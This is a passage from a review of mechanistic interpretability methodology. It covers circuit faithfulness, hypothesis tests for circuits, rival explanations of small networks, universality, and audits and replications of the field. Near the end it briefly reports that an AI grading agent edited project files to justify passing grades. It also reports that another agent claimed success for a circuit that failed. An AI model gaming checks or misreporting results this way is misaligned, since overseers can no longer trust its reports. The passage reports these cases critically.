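Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that contains the mover and inhibition heads described earlier in *Interpretability in the Wild*. This circuit lets GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. One can find the answer by listing the names so far, dropping any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, which typically makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Researchers still use the task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

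Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They replaced what one head sends to particular later components with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the preference for the right name fell sharply, that connection mattered. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
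| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to that next position and send the same signal |
| Inhibition | Pass the signal on, steering the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Do the name movers' job if those heads are missing |

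The induction heads have an unusual job here. Instead of predicting the next token, they help to locate the repeated name.

To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers with its average over sentences containing three different names. The circuit alone had an average score difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This percentage is the circuit's *faithfulness*.

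A circuit can have high faithfulness and still leave out components the model uses. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

They therefore also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it was, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found sets of heads that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for the right name, so the circuit must be missing something. It also doesn't explain the MLP layers, and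 the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are removed.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

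### How much does the 87% depend on the method?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure:

| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
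| Ablate at every token position instead of only the specified ones | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Higher |

The first change matters most, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues came closest to testing the original hypothesis when they ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies. The median score was then well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is also a failure, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, not exaggerate it.

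The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model scores the two names almost equally, the percentage can be enormous, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, so an average near 100% can hide errors in both directions.

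Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits, one that completes Python documentation and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Circuits built from latents can score further from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 7% and 348% for circuits that process ambiguous sentences.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if a circuit is a set of connections, researchers should ablate connections. But the replacement value partly determines the task. Averaging over sentences with three names removes information about *which* name comes next but keeps the information that *some* name does, so the 87% is a score for choosing between names. To find the heads that make the model output a name at all, researchers would have to replace activations with zeros instead.

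### Formal tests of circuits

A faithfulness score also doesn't say how high is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three tests with a clear pass or fail:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should beat the full model on about half of the inputs (40–60%) and lose on the rest.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
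- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should do more damage than removing most connections that were added to it at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were artificial, from transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit is known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. One of these chooses a later year to complete phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19".

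| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two layers, no MLPs | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Four layers, no MLPs | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

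None of the discovered circuits passed the equivalence test, one passed the independence test, and one or two passed the minimality test. The minimality count is uncertain because the Python circuit passes in the paper's main table but fails in an appendix, where fewer than half of its connections were significant.

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that recovered 99% of the model's performance on every input would fail, because it would never outperform the model. The indirect object circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of sentences, the best result of the four. But Miller and colleagues found a median faithfulness above 100%, which means that the circuit outperformed the model on more than half of their sentences. The results most likely differ because Shi and colleagues used activations from other sentences and did so at every token position. Both choices lower the score.

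Only one circuit passed the independence test, and that is weak evidence of independence because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a relationship. The induction data contained only 40 sequences, and the researchers didn't measure how often their test would miss a real relationship.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, an easier standard that the circuits met. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. However, the researchers could remove about half of the connections from the later-year circuit, and a fifth from the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

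So the discovered circuits contain components that matter for the task, but they don't separate cleanly from the rest of the model. The compiled transformers show that a clean circuit can pass the tests. But their parts were designed to do one job, while training a language model doesn't specifically favor keeping its tasks separate.

Even in a compiled transformer, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. In the model that calculates the proportion of x's, one connection carries information only about token positions. Miller and colleagues point out that this information is the same for every input of a given length, so replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, and the connection isn't counted as part of the circuit. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the connection is then included. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed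 to make mistakes on these models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

### Many explanations of one network

The tests so far check which components belong to a circuit. An explanation also has to say what those components do, which needs separate testing. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* that an explanation should match the network at each step and also when the steps are chained together. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. They note that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like days of the week) tested each step only on its own.

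But several explanations may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this from simpler operations:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

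(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers looked for circuits that gave the right answer on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, such as "and", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction. They started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, using the kind of intervention test that Sutter and colleagues studied. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly. Between them, the algorithms fit the network in 159 different ways.

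The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but not to one. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

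These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Adding a useless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, but not a rival theory. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so even perfect agreement rules out few explanations, whereas a language model's behaviour on varied text should rule out many more. But the two algorithms for XOR are different, and the usual causal test couldn't distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't resolve this either. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

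One response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network will do. This may be enough for someone who wants to control a model, but it is less satisfactory for universality, the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. If one network has many valid circuits, two researchers could find different circuits in identical networks.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

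This has happened with networks trained on group multiplication. A group is a set of operations where doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. The main example is the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in turn.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. For a candidate answer *c*, it then calculates

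score(*c*) = tr(*M*(*a*) *M*(*b*) *M*(*c*)⁻¹)

where *M*(*a*) is the matrix for shuffle *a*, and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. If *c* is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible score. For modular addition, the matrices are the rotations described earlier for days of the week.

A group has several basic sets of matrices that would work in this formula, called irreducible representations. The main network used two of them. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other is +1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. Scores from these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues used only those scores as the output, the error on new examples fell by 70%, so the remaining variation seemed to be noise.

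Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and the same kind of network, but concluded that the network uses *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. For example, the integers divide into even and odd numbers, and the 24 shuffles of five cards that move the second card to fourth place form a coset. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes trained networks in terms of approximate cosets.

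Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and that connects their explanations. In the simplest case, the network assigns a number to each of the five places in the deck. One neuron checks whether the combined shuffle moves the second card to fourth place. To do this, it compares two places:

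1. the place where the first shuffle puts the second card;
2. the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to fourth.

The neuron subtracts the first place's number from the second's. If the two places are the same, the combined shuffle moves the second card to fourth, and the difference is zero, so the neuron has no effect. If the difference is positive, the neuron lowers the score of all 24 shuffles in that coset. There is a neuron like this for every pair of starting and finishing places. The correct answer never loses points, and every wrong answer loses some as long as the five numbers differ.

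Both earlier explanations describe part of this. The numbers that the neurons add and subtract come from the 4 × 4 matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified, and each neuron affects the scores of a whole coset, as Stander and colleagues argued. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the two explanations "partially correct, yet incomparable", because the teams used different methods to support them.

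Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealised network from the explanation and calculated how far the correct answer's score was ahead of the others. If that lead is larger than any error the idealisation could introduce, the real network must also be right. For 45% of the networks trained on five-card shuffles, this method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% in a third of the time needed to check all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This test is much stricter than a faithfulness score. The guarantees were weaker for the other 55% of networks, so the explanation may be incomplete for them.

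#### Which parts were universal?

Chughtai and colleagues chose the task to test universality. They distinguished a strong version, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from a weak version, in which networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. All their networks seemed to use matrices in the same general way. But the irreducible representations they learned, how many they learned, and the order in which they learned them varied with the random starting weights.

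They took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong version. The later work changes their account of the algorithm, but not the finding that different networks use different matrices. Studying only one network would have revealed the general method the others used, but not which circuits they contained.

### Do language models share neurons and circuits?

Before testing whether a circuit recurs across language models, researchers have to decide what counts as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that components in two models could do the same job, form at the same time in training, occupy similar layers or connect to similar components. A circuit may be universal in one of these ways but not the others. Induction heads, the most widely reproduced circuit, are similar across models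 in several of them.

Trott tested when previous-token heads form and where they sit in the model, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all of them, after about 2 billion tokens, and formed earlier in larger models. A single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strength of the strongest previous-token head across training. The heads' positions were less consistent than their timing, even between runs of the same size. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results don't show that the heads play the same role in every model.

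There is less evidence for more complicated circuits. Wang and colleagues looked briefly for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Again, a few heads had most of the direct effect on the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name, so that model may do the task differently. Trott, however, cites work that found similar circuits in models trained on different languages.

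Individual neurons are much less consistent. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs. This counts against strong universality for neurons, but two models could still represent the same features along directions that don't line up with their neurons. Matching autoencoder latents between models avoids this problem, but even two autoencoders trained on the same model learn partly different latents.

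#### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Another approach is to compare whole representations without matching their parts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they get larger and train on more data, even if they train on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. One can measure convergence with a set of captioned images, by finding each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model's activations and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's. The more neighbours the two lists share, the more similar the representations are.

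In 2026, Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. found that such similarity measures are fragile. The choice of examples could affect a measure based on neighbours. If a set contains only five pictures of dogs, any two models that recognise dogs will tend to pick the same neighbours for each picture. With thousands of dog pictures, the models would have to agree on finer details, such as breed and pose, to get the same score.

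Even robust convergence would be only indirect evidence that circuits are universal. Two models could represent the same inputs as similar and still process them differently, just as the two algorithms for XOR reach the same answers by different steps.

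## How often do researchers test these hypotheses, and how do audits judge the evidence?

The stricter tests described so far make up a small part of a fast-growing literature. Several groups have tried to measure how small by counting papers, auditing their claims or rerunning their experiments.

### Counts for the linear hypothesis

In December 2025, Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the term "linear representation hypothesis" and found 612 papers. Only 16 were from before 2024, and 447 were from 2025. A keyword search is a crude measure because it also picked up a 1976 paper on how people picture numbers along a line, and presumably many papers that mention the hypothesis only in passing.

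They also sorted a smaller set of 67 papers by how each one uses the hypothesis. Some papers appear in more than one row.

| Use of the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Assumed, to justify a method | 38 |
| Supported with an example | 11 |
| Criticised or qualified in discussion | 7 |
| Challenged with a counterexample | 6 |
| Assumed, as a premise in a theory | 5 |
| Supported with a theoretical argument | 4 |
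| Tested statistically | 2 |
| Studied to find out when it holds | 1 |

More than half of the papers assume the hypothesis in order to use a linear method, such as a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. About 30% offer empirical evidence for or against it.

Lee and colleagues chose only papers that explicitly frame their work around the hypothesis, so these shares don't describe all research on linear structure. The selection leaves out influential earlier studies. In 2019, for example, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning showed that a linear probe could recover the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. They made the probe linear to stop it from learning to parse by itself, not to defend a hypothesis about networks.

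The figure of two statistical tests also makes the record look worse than it is. This table lists the Othello experiments only as an example, though their interventions could easily have failed. Some of the 38 papers that assume the hypothesis are also critical work, including the study that discovered absorption in autoencoders.

Lee and colleagues' main complaint is that papers often justify a linear method with evidence about a different layer or feature. If the hypothesis is false for the layer and feature a paper studies, the paper's observations remain valid, but its reason for choosing a linear method no longer holds, and a non-linear method might have found more.

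### An audit of causal claims

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a measurement. Suppose a researcher patches a few directions in a model's activations and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses those directions, the researcher must assume that the patch didn't activate a pathway that is usually inactive. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that this assumption can fail. Economists are expected to state such assumptions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

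They began with ten well-known papers, including the ones on the indirect object circuit and on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed these assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more partly did so. The other two distinguished such scores from causal claims, and both were critiques of existing methods.

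Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and only one person coded them. Some of the coding seems harsh. They recorded no attempt at falsification in the indirect object paper, although the paper reports searching for sets of heads that would expose gaps in its circuit and finding some. Lin and Liu also describe *Towards Monosemanticity* as a study of GPT-2, but it studied a one-layer transformer.

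A larger audit of 30 papers also found no section on identification assumptions, but it adds little to the evidence from the first ten papers. The two people who independently coded the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section.

The finer counts depended heavily on the coding rules. Lin and Liu counted the papers that substituted a score for an argument under two rules for settling disagreements between coders. The stricter rule gave 19 papers out of 30 and the looser rule gave 26. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions even partly. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the categories may also have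 been too vague.

Under the stricter rule, the coders found substitution in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but in only two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think published warnings about misleading patching results have made researchers in that area more careful, but seven papers are too few to establish this.

### Rerunning the experiments

Audits of papers can't show whether the results are right. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduced an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. Of the 30 interpretability projects the agent checked, over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support.

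The 90% failure rate does not measure how often published findings fail, partly because humans wrote only ten of the 30 projects. AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten replicated established papers and ten answered open-ended questions. A single failed item counted against a project, and one item penalised needlessly repeated code. The researchers also ran the evaluation three times and recorded a failure if any run found one.

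Some problems in the human projects were real obstacles, though. One paper reported probing experiments and tests of robustness to attack, but its published code contained neither. Another project included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

The judging also has weaknesses. Three of the paper's authors checked the agent's work, one person per project, and agreed with it more than 80% of the time. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and reported 51 that they had missed. But in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a passing grade, so the researchers restricted its access.

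AI agents are also unreliable at replicating studies. One agent, asked to replicate the indirect object circuit, concluded that its results strongly supported the original claim, even though its version of the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes repeat conclusions they remember from training.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used AI systems to test claims from 16 recent papers on topics such as emotion, reasoning and multilingual models. Each system received only the claim, without the paper or its code, and had to design its own experiment. This may be a stronger check than rerunning the original code, because it doesn't inherit the original mistakes. Human experts gave the best system, also called Mechanist, 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution, with scores for data use and analysis in between.

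These grades measure the quality of the AI's work, not how many of the 16 claims held up. An experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it came with a plausible explanation for the discrepancy. So neither study provides a reproduction rate for the field or for the hypotheses discussed here. A project called Second Look Research aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, which could eventually provide such a rate.

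### Graded case studies

The most direct attempt to rank the evidence comes from a website, Mechanistic Validity, last updated in May 2026. Its main pages name no author or institution, so its grades deserve only as much weight as the reasons it gives for them. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* cover 13 claims:

| Grade | Claims |
|---|---|
| Validated (within scope) | Modular addition in a small transformer; superposition in toy models |
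| Triangulated | Induction heads |
| Causally suggestive | The indirect object, later-year and Python documentation circuits; the Othello board; three others |
| Proposed | Autoencoder features; probing classifiers; gender bias circuits |

"Triangulated" means that several methods resting on different assumptions agree, so the finding would still hold if one of those assumptions failed. Induction heads get this grade because their weights, attention patterns, ablations and the timing of their formation are all evidence for the same mechanism. The indirect object circuit is graded lower because its faithfulness depends on the ablation method and there is little evidence that it generalises to other models. Autoencoder features are graded near the bottom, partly because the main evidence for them isn't independent of the procedure that produced them.

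This order fits the experiments covered so far, but the details are less reliable. The induction head case study relies on Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper and omits Yin and Steinhardt's comparison with function-vector heads. Its high grade is reasonable for the copying mechanism but not for the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning. The case study also describes the mechanism as having no redundancy, but then notes that larger models have redundant induction heads.

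Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* also states that no published paper has reached "Validated", which is hard to reconcile with the two claims listed at the top of the scale unless "within scope" is meant as a separate grade. The modular addition study was placed there because it supposedly explains every weight matrix, but Palumbo and colleagues pointed out that it tested each step of the explanation only separately.

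*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades methods rather than findings, based on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None of the four method families it considers meets all three standards. Probing meets the reproducibility standard but sparse autoencoders do not, which is consistent with the differences between autoencoder training runs.

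### Why are strict tests scarce?

One common explanation is that the field publishes quickly and informally. Anthropic published its founding papers on its own website, and many researchers post results on the forum LessWrong. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* shows how easily a mistake can get through. The researcher had half-written an account of a circuit in which one attention head drove one autoencoder feature, but the circuit disappeared under a second ablation method.

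But that correction was also a forum post, as were several of the critical tests covered earlier, including Redwood Research's causal scrubbing of induction heads and the test with nonsense categories that undermined the argument from perpendicular concepts. Anthropic also published outside researchers' comments alongside some of its papers, and some of those comments contained new experiments. Informal publication has made both speculation and criticism easier.

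A better explanation may be that checking other people's work brings few rewards. According to Lan and colleagues, researchers under pressure to publish new papers gain little prestige from replications, negative results or corrections to one part of an existing study. Many such results never become papers and end up in Discord servers and social media threads, where newcomers won't find them and they may be deleted.

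Lan and colleagues argue this from experience in the field and offer no survey data. Large negative results can attract attention, as when Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. The difficulty is probably greater for small results, or for researchers who aren't well known.

Barez and colleagues write that researchers often report carefully selected examples, or tasks on which their method happens to work well. Readers then can't tell how often the method fails.

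Finally, some of these hypotheses may go untested because researchers use them as tools. Someone who wants to steer a model needs a direction that works, and has little reason to investigate whether concepts in general are directions. Researchers are likely to blame the prompts or the choice of concept if steering fails, and to design a better autoencoder if the current one misses a feature. Either response may be right, but the hypothesis can then survive many failures without anyone counting them against it. In Lee and colleagues' table, 38 papers use the hypothesis to justify a method, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show why the hypothesis went untested in those papers.

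### Can assumptions be justified by the research they enable?

Some critics see a more basic problem than a shortage of tests. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced disappointing results, as should be expected. In their view, large networks are complex systems, and it may be impossible to reduce their behaviour to small mechanisms that people can understand. They favour a top-down approach that starts with high-level patterns in a model's representations. If they are right, more careful testing of individual circuits would mostly confirm that the field had chosen the wrong level of description.

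The usual defence of relying on untested hypotheses is that a young field has to assume something before it can test anything. Olah and colleagues presented their claims as speculative, and the claims led to research that could expose their faults. Researchers had to build autoencoders before they could compare them with random baselines, and they needed a precise definition of induction heads to show that few-shot learning depends more on other heads.

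This is a good reason to make the assumptions, but a poor one to keep relying on them once they have been tested. It also requires researchers to count failures against a hypothesis. If they credit the hypothesis when a tool works but blame the tool when it fails, the research that the hypothesis enables can't justify it.

Lan and colleagues take a position between the two. They think the field benefited from starting out flexible, when nobody knew what good practice looked like, but now has enough experience to adopt some standards. They also answer the objection that practical success is enough evidence. Saying that a model "steers well" requires a definition of steering well, and a benchmark may leave out the cases that matter in use.

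The top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott propose as an alternative also depend on at least the weak form of the linear hypothesis, because they often look for directions that represent concepts such as honesty.

### Proposals for reform

In 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a system of continuous public review to complement ordinary peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and partial experiments on a shared platform, where others could comment on them or continue the work. Each contribution would appear on its author's profile, so people could build a reputation for checking results. Users would also debate guidelines, such as a rule that circuit studies must run a particular test, and revise them as evidence came in.

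The most ambitious part is a record of what each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the system would lower the estimated probability of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. For example, a page on the linear hypothesis could list the papers that assume it, along with the model, layer and feature in each case. Given a new counterexample, the system would then flag only the papers it affects. AI agents would trace these dependencies and humans would check their work.

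Lan and colleagues developed the idea for the platform partly in response to the dispute over group multiplication. The platform needs many active users, which it doesn't yet have. Its main incentive, a public portfolio of reviews, will help careers only if employers come to value it. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't decided who would govern the guidelines or how anyone would enforce them.

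Other proposals focus more on individual papers than on the community as a whole. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge the worry that such sections could become boilerplate.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on models they haven't yet studied. In a case like Othello, researchers could still change the labels after a failed test, but they would have to show that the new labels also worked on another network.

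*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats evaluating an explanation as a sampling problem. The researcher draws inputs and interventions at random, scores each result, and estimates the average score with a margin of error that remains valid even if they check the results as they arrive and stop early. This would show whether a faithfulness of 87% could be due to chance in which sentences were tested, but not which ablation method to use.
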